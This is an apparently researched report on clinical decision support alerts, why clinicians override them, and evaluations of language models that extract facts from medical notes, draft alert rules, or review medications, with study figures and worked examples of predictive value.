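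Tsang and colleagues' own analysis covers 74 randomized trials of digital tools in primary care, published up to June 2025. For decision support used alone, the odds ratio for safer medication practice was 1.21. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 39.4% of patients receive the right care without the software, the odds are 0.65. Multiplying by 1.21 gives odds of 0.79, or 44% of patients, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. That is close to the 4.4 points that Kwan and colleagues found for prescribing. The odds ratio was 1.75 when clinicians also received reports on their own performance. For adverse events, it was 1.17 in favor of digital tools, but that figure comes from only 12 trials, most of which combined several kinds of tool. Small trials also tended to report larger effects, so some unsuccessful trials may have gone unpublished.

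Conventional decision support therefore brings a modest benefit. Kwan and colleagues excluded trials that compared two systems with each other, so their result cannot show how much a rule would improve by using the notes. A meta-analysis by Kouri and colleagues (2022), summarized on the blog Healthcare Economist, suggests that missing data may matter. On average, clinicians took up the software's advice 34.2% of the time, and uptake was higher when the project team had first checked whether the patient data behind the advice were available and of good quality. However, only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake.

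### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Drug allergy alerts in hospitals are near the top of that range, with *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) reporting that studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find override rates above 90%.

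Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, analyzed 342,338 allergy alerts about opioid painkillers at two Boston hospitals. Clinicians overrode a growing share of the alerts over the decade studied, reaching 89.7% in 2013. This was partly because 38.2% of the reactions in the allergy list were side effects, such as an upset stomach, rather than immune reactions.

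High override rates also occur outside the United States. Clinicians overrode 95% of the 4.4 million alerts counted in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals. Hospital wards had 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. The record contained no reason for the override for 37.7% of the alerts.

Reviewers judge whether an override was appropriate by comparing it with the patient's chart and the relevant guidelines. The share they judge appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. In one study of outpatient prescribing that Poly and colleagues tabulate, reviewers judged 92% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of alerts about drug interactions or about doses for patients with poor kidney function. The share also depends on the place and the reviewers' criteria. In the Saudi hospitals,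 allergy alerts were among the types that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately. Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five found more adverse drug events.

### False allergy alerts in Alabama

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined how many allergy alerts a hospital could have avoided with data it already held. They studied all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers received at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023, which involved 9,111 patients. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 9.7% of the alerts, the prescribed drug was itself on the patient's allergy list. The rest were for a different drug from the same class or a related group.

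For each alert, the researchers checked whether the patient had received the same drug before. The patient had in 70% of cases. In 52%, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy, which suggests that the drug had done no serious harm. In 56%, the patient received it again under a new order after 2023. All this evidence came from coded fields (the allergy list, drug orders and records of doses given). The researchers used language software only to standardize the descriptions of past reactions.

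They conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts safely. The lower figure is easier to defend, because the 70% includes patients who received the drug only before the allergy entry, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Even the 52% assumes that patients tolerated the drug. A dose record shows only that a nurse gave it, and the patient may have developed a rash that appears only in a note. Notes could therefore make a rule that suppresses alerts based on past doses safer, although the rule can identify most of the likely false alerts without them.

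### A blood pressure alert for kidney patients

Allergy alerts simply warn about an order. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that, like the statin reminder, recommended treatment. It was part of a randomized trial in 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, the alert proposed a drug or a higher dose, a blood test and an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it to the next visit or override it with a reason.

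The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors deferred it 182 times (14.6%) and overrode it 742 times (59.6%). They gave these reasons for the overrides:

| Reason selected | Overrides | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 25% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 24% |
| Other | 81 | 11% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1% |

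In 62% of overrides, the reason given referred to a repeat measurement or a conversation with the patient. The notes lacked this information too, because the doctor had not yet taken the second reading or talked to the patient.

Doctors also typed 98 comments. Some wrote that the patient had not tolerated the recommended type of drug, for example because it had caused angioedema, a dangerous swelling. Others wrote that home readings were excellent, that the patient refused, or that a specialist was managing the blood pressure. One demanded the removal of an alert that stopped a visit from starting.

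Some of these facts belonged in structured fields. The alert was designed to propose a different drug if the allergy list contained a reaction to the first choice, so a complete list should have prevented the angioedema case. A history of high potassium, another common objection, should be visible in the laboratory results. Refusals and home readings are more likely to appear only in the notes, and in those cases a system that read the notes might have withheld the alert or changed its advice.

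### What an override means

In the trial, systolic blood pressure fell significantly more among patients whose doctors saw the alert. Of these patients, 49.9% received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not see it. Many doctors evidently dismissed the alert and later ordered the treatment another way, so a hospital that judged the alert by its overrides would probably have switched it off.

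Accepting an alert doesn't prove that its advice was right. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor appeared to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake. One patient noticed that the visit summary listed a blood pressure drug they had never taken.

Prescribers can also override alerts out of habit. In Alabama, they overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. If prescribers dismiss likely false alarms and possibly genuine warnings at the same rate, the override rate is almost no guide to which alerts were correct. The reasons they select are not much better evidence, since doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate the alert and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default.

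Interviews suggest that frequent overrides, which researchers often treat as a measure of alert fatigue, do not always mean that doctors are fatigued. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some said they clicked alerts away automatically, and one compared it to "whack-a-mole". Others quickly recognized and dismissed familiar alerts without feeling fatigued, and an alert dismissed this way could still be useful as a reminder. Still others found alerts tiring because they read and considered them. The interviews cannot show how common each experience is.

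### Why alerts go wrong

The causes of bad alerts fall into four groups, and reading the notes would help mainly with the first.

| Cause | Example | Would reading the notes help? |
|---|---|---|
| The deciding fact is only in the notes | A patient has refused the drug | Yes, if the note is current |
| The rule is badly designed | An allergy alert ignores doses that the patient has already received | Seldom; the data are often in fields |
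| The alert appears at the wrong time | A treatment alert blocks the start of a visit | No |
| The wrong person receives it | A doctor who does not manage the patient's blood pressure is asked to treat it | Sometimes, if a letter names the responsible specialist |

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) counted about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, between January and June 2023. The count left out drug interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of the 1,500 or so alerts produced nearly half of all overrides.

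Eight of the 11 alerts had appeared at a steady rate throughout, and a panel of more than thirty specialists discussed why staff overrode them. The panel attributed the overrides to regulatory requirements for four alerts, poor design for three and overlapping work for one. The most frequent alert, a prompt for doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, appeared 303,166 times. It often appeared before the pharmacist had finished their part of the verification, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if the problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the admission. The panel did not blame missing notes for any of the eight, but it discussed the alerts in general and did not review individual patients' records.

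The other three alerts had suddenly become more frequent. One of them warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. The hospital had just ended universal masking after the COVID-19 pandemic, while the alert's logic was correct and unchanged. A rule can therefore start to misfire when hospital practices change.

In none of these studies did researchers search the notes behind the overridden alerts, so the results support only a rough estimate of how many overrides happened because the alerts ignored the notes. For the kidney alert, the 98 comments amount to 13% of the overrides. Adding every override marked "will review chart" gives at most 286, or 39%, assuming that each review would have found a fact in the notes. Both figures depend on the reasons doctors chose to give, and the true share is probably nearer 13%, since some comments concerned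 timing or responsibility. For the Alabama allergy alerts, the fields already held evidence of earlier doses in 70% of cases. The notes might have been the only source of such evidence in the other 30%, though better matching of related drugs would remove some of those cases. For the eight Mayo alerts, the share appears to be close to zero.

Missing notes therefore seem to cause a minority of overrides, mostly of alerts recommending a treatment that the patient has already refused or that has caused side effects. But override logs record only the alerts that appeared, so they leave out patients who should have received one and didn't, such as those who got no vaccination reminder after losing their spleen because nobody had coded the operation. Notes may be more useful for finding these patients than for silencing unnecessary alerts.

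### Repairs that keep the notes out

Hospitals can remove many bad alerts by reviewing them one at a time. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a program at Vanderbilt called Clickbusters, in which 24 physicians and informatics specialists put alerts through a ten-step review. It eliminated 70,000 unnecessary alerts a week, a reduction of 15%. Such reviews take a lot of expert time and need repeating, and improvements get harder to find once reviewers have made the easy ones.

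An alert can often be fixed by adding a condition on a field that the rule did not check. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* gives the example of a cholesterol screening reminder that appears for a patient in hospice care, which an exclusion would prevent. The Alabama researchers propose a similar fix, a check for earlier doses. Other alerts need to go to a different person or appear at a different time, and someone must have the authority to change them. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, conclude from a review of research on nurses that skill with digital systems cannot make up for poor usability or unclear accountability.

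Correcting the coded data can also fix many alerts at once. When staff remove a wrong allergy entry, every later rule that checks the allergy list uses the corrected record. About one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record, but according to Elkhalifa and colleagues, fewer than one in ten of those entries reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. Many date from a childhood rash or stomach upset that nobody investigated. These entries lead doctors to choose other antibiotics, which cause more gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile* and longer hospital stays. Staff who are not allergists can use a short scoring rule, PEN-FAST, to find low-risk patients and give them a supervised dose of penicillin. In the study that produced the rule, fewer than 1% of the low-risk group reacted.

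The allergy entry often contains too little detail to judge the risk, so some teams are building tools that read the history of the reaction from free text. Elkhalifa and colleagues warn that a false allergy label does harm that nobody notices, while removing a true one can cause an immediate reaction. A hospital that corrects its allergy list therefore has to set a strict limit on how often true labels are removed, whichever method it uses.

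Language models can help find faulty alerts without reading any patient's notes. Clinicians at Vanderbilt typed 85,886 comments on alerts in one year, far more than staff could review by hand. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and two physicians summarize 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five specialists then rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. Both sets scored about 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, but GPT-4's scored higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7). The specialists reported no hallucinations.

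Such comments can expose errors in a rule's logic. At one hospital, an alert recommended insulin, and clinicians kept replying that the patient was already on it. Investigators found that the rule missed certain earlier doses. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers used an older text classifier to pick out important comments and found malfunctions in 26% of the rules. But specialists still have to decide whether a complaint points to a faulty rule or to a clinician who disagrees with sound advice.

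### Language models that improve or write the rules

Language models can also suggest changes to the rules. In the 2023 Vanderbilt study, ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, received descriptions of seven alerts and produced 36 suggestions. Five specialists rated these alongside 29 suggestions from human experts, again without knowing the source. They found ChatGPT's suggestions about as relevant and easy to understand as the experts', but less useful (2.7 against 3.5 out of 5), and few could be used without editing. One named a drug, "etanerfigut", that does not seem to exist. Still, nine of the 20 best-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT.

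Writing a whole set of rules is harder. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, tested eight models against a system that two hospitals had used to monitor COVID-19 patients. The patients reported symptoms and measurements several times a day, and 41 rules written by senior clinicians sorted each report into red (high risk), green (low risk), amber (the default) or uncertain (data missing). The researchers asked each model to write such rules as code, ten times in each of six styles of instruction. They ran the code on 3,277 reports from 109 patients and counted how often it gave the same result as the clinicians' rules.

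In a first round, the researchers did not tell two older models which patient data to use, and the models often wrote rules about public health measures, such as curfews and the size of gatherings, instead of individual patients. Once the instructions listed the right variables, average agreement with the clinicians' rules ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the style of instruction. The highest average came from Grok-4, which wrote a clinical protocol first, then monitoring rules, then the code. Results also varied between repetitions of the same request. With one style of instruction, agreement for OpenAI's o1-mini ranged from 4% to 87%.

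The researchers inspected the code and found conditions that overwrote an earlier, correct assessment. Some rule sets also failed to label a report as uncertain when data were missing, so a patient who had not entered an oxygen reading could receive a risk level that the data did not support.

The scores measure agreement with one team's rules, not whether patients received the right level of care, and other clinicians might have set different thresholds. The models saw neither the hospitals' rules nor any patient data, so they had to guess the thresholds. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Sivasothy and colleagues suggest using a model's rules as a first draft for clinicians to correct, which could mean fewer meetings between clinicians and programmers. Clinicians can read and test the draft before it affects any patient, but the finished rules still depend on what someone has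 entered in the fields.

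## Tests of language models as extractors of facts from notes

A language model can also extract the missing entries from the notes and leave the decision to a rule or a clinician. The main questions are then how often the extracted facts are right and how often they must be right before software can act on them.

### Three stages to find statin problems

The Vanderbilt team's statin extractor works in three stages: a word-matching filter, a second filter run by GPT-4o, and a classifier. The first filter missed no relevant notes but let many irrelevant ones through. According to Vanderbilt Health, the extractor found that 6.4% of patients (about 3,000 people) had a documented intolerance, 0.7% (about 330) had a contraindication, and 2.9% (about 1,400) had turned down a statin.

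The classifier's high F1 scores cover only notes that reached the last stage and leave out patients whose notes GPT-4o wrongly discarded in the previous stage. Vanderbilt Health reports the specificity of GPT-4o's stage but not its sensitivity, so how many patients were missed this way is unknown.

Vanderbilt Health calls one group "deferral", while the team's 2025 conference abstract, *Integrating Rule-Based NLP and Large Language Models for Statin Information Extraction*, calls it "patient refusal". The difference matters because a patient who wants to try a diet first should be asked again in a few months, while one who has firmly refused should perhaps be asked only once a year. If both get the same code, a rule cannot repeat the reminder at the right time for each.

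### Why rare facts produce false alarms

In this illustrative example, software reads the notes of 10,000 patients in a single pass. The prevalence figures are Vanderbilt's, but the sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 97% are invented.

| | Intolerance (6.4%) | Refusal or deferral (2.9%) | Contraindication (0.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the fact in their notes | 640 | 290 | 70 |
| Correctly found | 608 | 276 | 67 |
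| Missed | 32 | 14 | 3 |
| False alarms | 281 | 291 | 298 |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 49% | 18% |

The number of true findings falls from column to column, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all patients lack the fact in every column.

Suppose the clinic lets each finding switch off the statin reminder automatically. For intolerance, the software would silence the reminder for 889 patients, 281 of them without a documented reason. Missing a case only leaves an unnecessary alert in place, but wrongly finding one removes a reminder that the patient may have needed. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, on-screen advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average. If this reminder had that effect and all 281 patients were due a statin, about 16 of them would go untreated because of the software,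 while doctors would be spared 608 useless alerts. Some clinics might accept that. For contraindications, about 17 patients would go untreated, and doctors would be spared only 67 useless alerts.

To reach a positive predictive value of 90% at the same sensitivity, the software would need a specificity of 99.3% for intolerance and 99.93% for contraindications. For contraindications, it could raise only about one false alarm per 1,300 patients, so reviewers would have to read thousands of records to confirm that specificity.

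One way to raise the positive predictive value without a better model is to filter patients by words in their notes first, as Vanderbilt did. If the filter passes 1,500 of the 10,000 patients, including every true case, only 860 patients without intolerance reach the model. At a specificity of 97%, the model then produces 26 false alarms instead of 281, and the positive predictive value rises to 96%. For contraindications it rises to 61%. These figures are probably optimistic, because notes that pass a statin filter are the ones most likely to confuse the model.

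The other way is to read the notes only of patients who are about to trigger the alert, among whom the fact is more common. In a study described in an abstract in *2025 AMA Research Challenge* (2025), GPT-4o read the cardiology notes of 6,534 patients with coronary artery disease and found 804 (12.3%) whose statin intolerance was in the notes but not in the coded fields. At that prevalence, the illustrative software would have a positive predictive value of 82%. Such facts are more common still among patients who are not getting the recommended treatment. *Leveraging structured and unstructured electronic health record* examined US veterans who had cardiovascular disease but were not taking a high-intensity statin, and found at least one documented reason for this in 47% of the notes.

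A study of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows the same effect in real data. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) had a model list the signs and symptoms in admission notes from five Massachusetts hospitals. An infectious disease physician reviewed 303 of the notes using the same instructions. According to CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis*, the model's accuracy was 99.3% and its specificity 99.6%, but it found only 69.7% of the symptoms the physician found, and only 68.4% of those it reported were correct. These figures imply that any given symptom was present about 1% of the time. Accuracy is almost uninformative for facts this rare, because a program that never reported a symptom would have been right almost 99% of the time.

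### A model inside a rule

A language model can extract facts from notes overnight and store them as codes. In *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026) instead call the model while the rule is running. Clinical Quality Language is a standard language for writing decision support rules. Its rules can check whether a patient has a diabetes code or takes insulin, but not whether the notes describe signs of infection.

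Eapen and colleagues modified the software that runs these rules. When a condition refers to a note, a language model translates the condition into an ordinary sentence, such as "Documented diagnosis of Myocardial infarction and cardiac catheterization procedure, with ST elevations finding." The software splits long notes into pieces that fit into the model's context window, and the model extracts the relevant facts from each piece. The model then uses these facts to classify the condition as true or false. The rule uses that answer as if it had come from a field, and handles coded data as before. People can therefore still read and audit the rule, and the model has little opportunity to invent anything because it can only return true or false.

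The researchers wrote 100 conditions about real hospital notes, half of them true and half false, and tested two small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini judged 72% correctly, with 17 false positives and 11 misses. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B judged 93% correctly, with three false positives and four misses. In a clinic, far fewer of the conditions would be true. With the same error rates, Llama's positive predictive value would fall from 94% to about 51% for a fact as common as statin intolerance at Vanderbilt, and to about 10% for one as rare as a contraindication.

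A "false" answer is also ambiguous, because Eapen and colleagues counted a condition as false if the note lacked the information. The rule therefore gets the same answer for a patient who has never had a heart attack and for one whose heart attack the note doesn't mention. They plan to add a step that detects uncertain answers and passes them to a person.

### Allergy alerts for invented patients

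De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2024), in *HELIOT*, applied extraction to allergy alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, their program looks up its ingredients and collects the patient's notes about past reactions. GPT-4o then grades the severity of the reaction and assigns the case to one of seven categories, such as a reaction to the same ingredient, or a reaction to a related drug in a patient who has since tolerated this one. A fixed rule uses the category and severity to choose between an alert that interrupts the doctor, a quieter message, and no message. For example, an order for cephalexin should produce no alert if the patient once had a mild rash from the related antibiotic amoxicillin but has since taken cephalexin without trouble.

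The researchers tested the program on 1,000 synthetic patients. It made almost no mistakes, with an average F1 score of 98.7 across the seven categories, and gave the same answers in five runs. It would have interrupted the doctor in 455 cases, compared with 959 for a simulated conventional system.

That reduction depends mostly on the mix of cases the researchers chose. In 355 of the 504 avoided interruptions, the invented patient had already tolerated the drug, and the other 149 were milder reactions that the rule assigns to a quieter message. The researchers based the mix on published studies, but a different mix would have changed the result. The invented notes also recorded the timing, type and symptoms of each reaction, along with any later tolerance. Real notes often leave such details out, so the test shows that GPT-4o can sort reactions when they are clearly described. In the Alabama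 hospital, checking the coded records of earlier doses might have removed at least half of the allergy alerts, so the benefit of reading notes is in the cases that such a check cannot settle.

### Asking the clinician to confirm

A hospital that doesn't trust the extracted facts enough to act on them can ask a clinician to approve each one. Clinicians using MiADE, the London hospital's program that suggests diagnoses, write a note and send it to the program, which returns suggested codes within the record system. The codes enter the problem list only if the clinician accepts them. MiADE uses smaller, specially trained models to match words to a medical vocabulary, and another set of models to judge whether the condition is confirmed, suspected, absent or in the past.

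Jiang-Kells and colleagues tested the program on 50 discharge summaries. Its positive predictive value was 83% and its sensitivity 85% for finding mentions of diagnoses, but these fell to 65% and 75% when it also had to get the context right. A useful suggestion needs both the right diagnosis and the right context, so the hospital limited the program to sections laid out as lists, where context is easier to judge.

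Five doctors took an average of 14 seconds to enter ten diagnoses by confirming MiADE's suggestions, against 132 seconds when they searched for the codes themselves. The test notes used the vocabulary's own terms, so this saving is close to the largest possible. In live use between late February and early May 2024, the program processed 1,645 documents, and clinicians added 317 of its suggestions, about one for every five documents, to the records of 111 patients.

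Jiang-Kells and colleagues argue that errors are unlikely to cause harm because a person reviews every suggestion. But the hospital's own risk assessment listed as a hazard that clinicians might not check the suggestions properly. If clinicians accept suggestions as routinely as prescribers dismiss allergy alerts, false diagnoses will enter the coded record, and every rule that uses the problem list will then treat them as true.

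### Comparisons across models and questions

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, compared 46 models on 380 admission and discharge notes from two American hospitals. They asked each model, one question at a time, whether the patient had each of 29 conditions. The best F1 score was only 72.5. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models. The models tested were old when the study appeared in November 2026, so current models may well do better.

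Models with similar F1 scores made very different errors:

| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 83.1% | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 69.7% | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5% | 65.1% | 71.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 15.1% | 26.3 |

The last model, which is very small, answered yes almost every time, so its positive predictive value is about the prevalence of the conditions. Of the other three, GPT-4 would be the best choice for switching alerts off, where a false finding does the most harm. Llama 3.1 would be better for finding patients who may need a reminder, as long as someone checks the results.

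Results also varied by condition. Claude and GPT models scored about 93 for high blood pressure but about 77 for drug abuse, which only nine patients had. Some conditions require inference, for example from a drug or a laboratory value, and Mukherjee and colleagues used one fixed prompt throughout. The reference labels may also have contributed. A medical student labeled one hospital's notes and a first-year radiology resident labeled the other's. A senior radiologist made spot checks, but no two people labeled the same note independently. Vanderbilt's much higher scores came from three narrow categories and notes that had already passed two filters.

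Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, obtained better results with specific questions. They gave models the records of 183 people who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment, and asked about details such as the side of the tumor, its receptors and the treatments given. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for a program that searched for matching words.

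An oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong. Fifteen were correct, 15 contained clinically unimportant errors, and 48 (2.9% of all answers) contained clinically significant errors, or about one for every four patients. This count excludes any wrong answers that the grader had marked correct.

The questions were also easier than those that come up in a clinic. One oncologist wrote the reference answers, then answered the questions again two months later without seeing the first set. The oncologist gave the same answer both times for 87.4% of the questions, and the researchers dropped the rest. The dropped questions were presumably those where the record was ambiguous, and where a model would also be most likely to go wrong. The prompts also listed the permitted answers.

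When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, Llama 3.1 gave an equivalent answer 97.3% of the time. In 16 cases, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.1%, but an 8-bit version, which is compressed less, scored only 65.1%. A hospital therefore needs to repeat its tests if it edits its prompt or compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware.

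### Typical reading errors

Negation is still a problem. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* covers 2,000 Dutch patients who saw their family doctor about a chest infection. Of the notes that mentioned a cough, 98.2% recorded that the patient had one, but of those that mentioned fever, 56.9% recorded that the patient did not have it. A program that ignored negation would be right about most coughs but wrong about fever more than half the time. Jiang-Kells and colleagues warn that their program could find "lung cancer" in "abnormalities found in lung, cancer not detected", where the words belong to separate statements.

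A model can also assign a fact to the wrong person or time. One of Eapen and colleagues' example rules looks for facial weakness in a patient with high blood pressure and a family history of stroke. If the model misses the word "family", the rule will treat a relative's stroke as the patient's own. Even capable models have trouble with timing. Mukherjee and colleagues did not tell their models to separate current conditions from past ones, and suspect that the models did not reliably do so unprompted. In the Finnish study, results varied most on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, with accuracy between 4.7% and 98.7% depending on the model. Answering that question requires finding two events and putting them in order.

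Abbreviations and local writing habits cause other errors. MiADE interpreted "analgesia", which doctors use to mean pain medication, as an inability to feel pain. Many of its misses came from misspellings or unfamiliar phrasing. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) applied medical language models that they had trained on American notes to notes from a Pakistani hospital network. F1 scores for finding medical concepts fell by at least 15%, and training on local notes recovered much of the loss. Without any local training, GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, did better on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones. The Finnish researchers found no consistent advantage for models specialized in medicine or in Finnish. Both results favor general models, although a hospital would still have to test one on its own notes.

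A vague question can get a correct answer that isn't useful. *MedAlign* (2023), a collection of instructions that clinicians wrote for language models, includes the question of whether a patient has ever been on a statin. Three clinicians wrote reference answers for the same patient. One listed the side effects of four statins, another wrote that two had been stopped because of muscle pain and lack of effect, and the third named those two drugs without giving a reason. All three answers count as correct, but a rule that decides whether to recommend a statin could not use the third.

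### Finding the right note in a long record

The Finnish researchers gave each model the whole record, and accuracy fell only slightly as records got longer. Llama 3.1 scored 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% on the longest. But the hospital had supplied only information relevant to breast cancer, and no record was longer than about 27,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy falls much more when records exceed a model's limit. A Finnish-language model that accepts at most 8,192 tokens scored 92.6% on the shortest records and 6.2% on the longest.

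Complete hospital records can be far longer. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), 65 of the 68 patients had more than 50,000 tokens of notes. The researchers compared long inputs with dense retrieval, which converts each document and the question into embeddings and selects the documents most similar to the question. Retrieving 50 documents per patient recovered about as many of the relevant facts as a long input did. The researchers estimate retrieval would cut the cost of running the benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 by 86%.

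The researchers tested three cheaper models with retrieval and with the most recent notes instead. Retrieval raised the share of facts recovered by 18 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, six for Claude Haiku 4.5 and three for GPT-5.4 Nano. In some cases the evidence was already in the model's input, but the model missed it among duplicated text and unclear dates. Copied notes can therefore make a model miss a fact, as well as preserve outdated ones.

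Giving a model less text can improve extraction even from a single note. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* compared three ways of extracting 18 kinds of facts from 20,000 notes, using six models. The average F1 score was 79 when the models received the full note, 86 when passages were selected by embeddings, and 90 when passages were selected by the medical terms they contained. The last method used less than a fifth of the text. Models using retrieval can still make mistakes. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction* (Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive, 2026) used retrieval to answer questions about one hospital note, and its two models got 76% and 78% right. Because the test covered a single note and two older models, it is weak evidence about retrieval in general.

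Some systems have to use retrieval, such as a live sepsis warning system whose patients' notes can exceed its model's input limit. Retrieval is riskiest when the task is to confirm that something is absent. A system can reliably answer no to "Has this patient ever reacted to penicillin?" only if it has searched every relevant note, and the retrieval step may have left out the only one that mentions a reaction.

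### Finished records and live ones

Missed facts are hard to count even in old records. In the Estonian study of stopped drugs, an expert checked 100 statin histories for overlooked reasons and found one in two of them, although neither also named the right drug. That small rate matters because the model had found nothing in the great majority of the histories. Extrapolating to all of them, *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* estimates sensitivity for any stated reason at 82%, with a confidence interval from 57% to 97%. The model's positive predictive value for reasons was 96%, which the researchers could measure far more precisely because they only had to check what it had found. Many extraction studies probably count false findings more accurately than missed ones.

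Mukherjee and colleagues used 200 discharge notes, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay to describe all of it. Software that advises a doctor on the second day has only the notes written so far, which may be brief, tentative or wrong. Accuracy on discharge notes may therefore overstate how well an extractor would supply facts when a rule needs them. A hospital can measure the difference by running the extractor in silent mode, on live patients but without showing clinicians the output, and recording which facts were available each time an alert appeared.

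## Tests of language models that give the advice themselves

When a language model writes the advice itself, researchers usually test it on past records and compare its advice with clinicians' judgment or with what later happened to the patient.

### Medication reviews from coded data

The software that mistakenly recommended ramipril to a man with good home blood pressure readings was being tested for *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. The researchers obtained coded records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They gave individual records to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and asked it to find medication problems that needed action and propose a remedy.

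The researchers selected 300 patients. A hundred met at least one of ten standard indicators of risky prescribing. Another hundred met none but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their practice. The last hundred also met none, and the software had flagged half of them. The researchers dropped 23 patients because of poor data, and a clinician specializing in medication safety reviewed the other 277.

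The software flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem (100% sensitivity) and correctly found no problem in 59 of the other 71 (83.1% specificity). But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and its remedy was fully correct for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients in whom it correctly found no problem, its answers were completely correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

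Even the sensitivity is probably overestimated, because the clinician saw the software's answers while judging each case, and a problem that neither of them noticed does not count as missed. The software also gave inconsistent answers when the researchers ran it repeatedly. It flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before, but passed only 62.9% of those it had passed before. From these rates the researchers estimated that its accuracy should have been at most 87.8%, yet the clinician agreed with it in 95.7% of cases. They attribute the difference to the clinician having seen its answers.

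The sample also contained a far higher share of patients with problems than a general practice would. If one patient in ten had a problem and the specificity stayed the same, about 40% of the software's flags would be correct, compared with 94.5% in the study.

The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without asking the specialist who managed the disease |
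| Ignoring the patient's circumstances | 49 | Advised restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding British practice | 30 | Mistook two strengths of ramipril, prescribed together to make up one dose, for a duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Claimed that a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate contained an opioid |
| Unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

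Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. In most of the others, the software had the relevant medical knowledge but applied it badly, so access to a drug reference would not have helped. A clinician also judged how much harm each failure would have caused if someone had followed the advice without checking it. About 48% would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm because the software advised stopping verapamil immediately, without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate.

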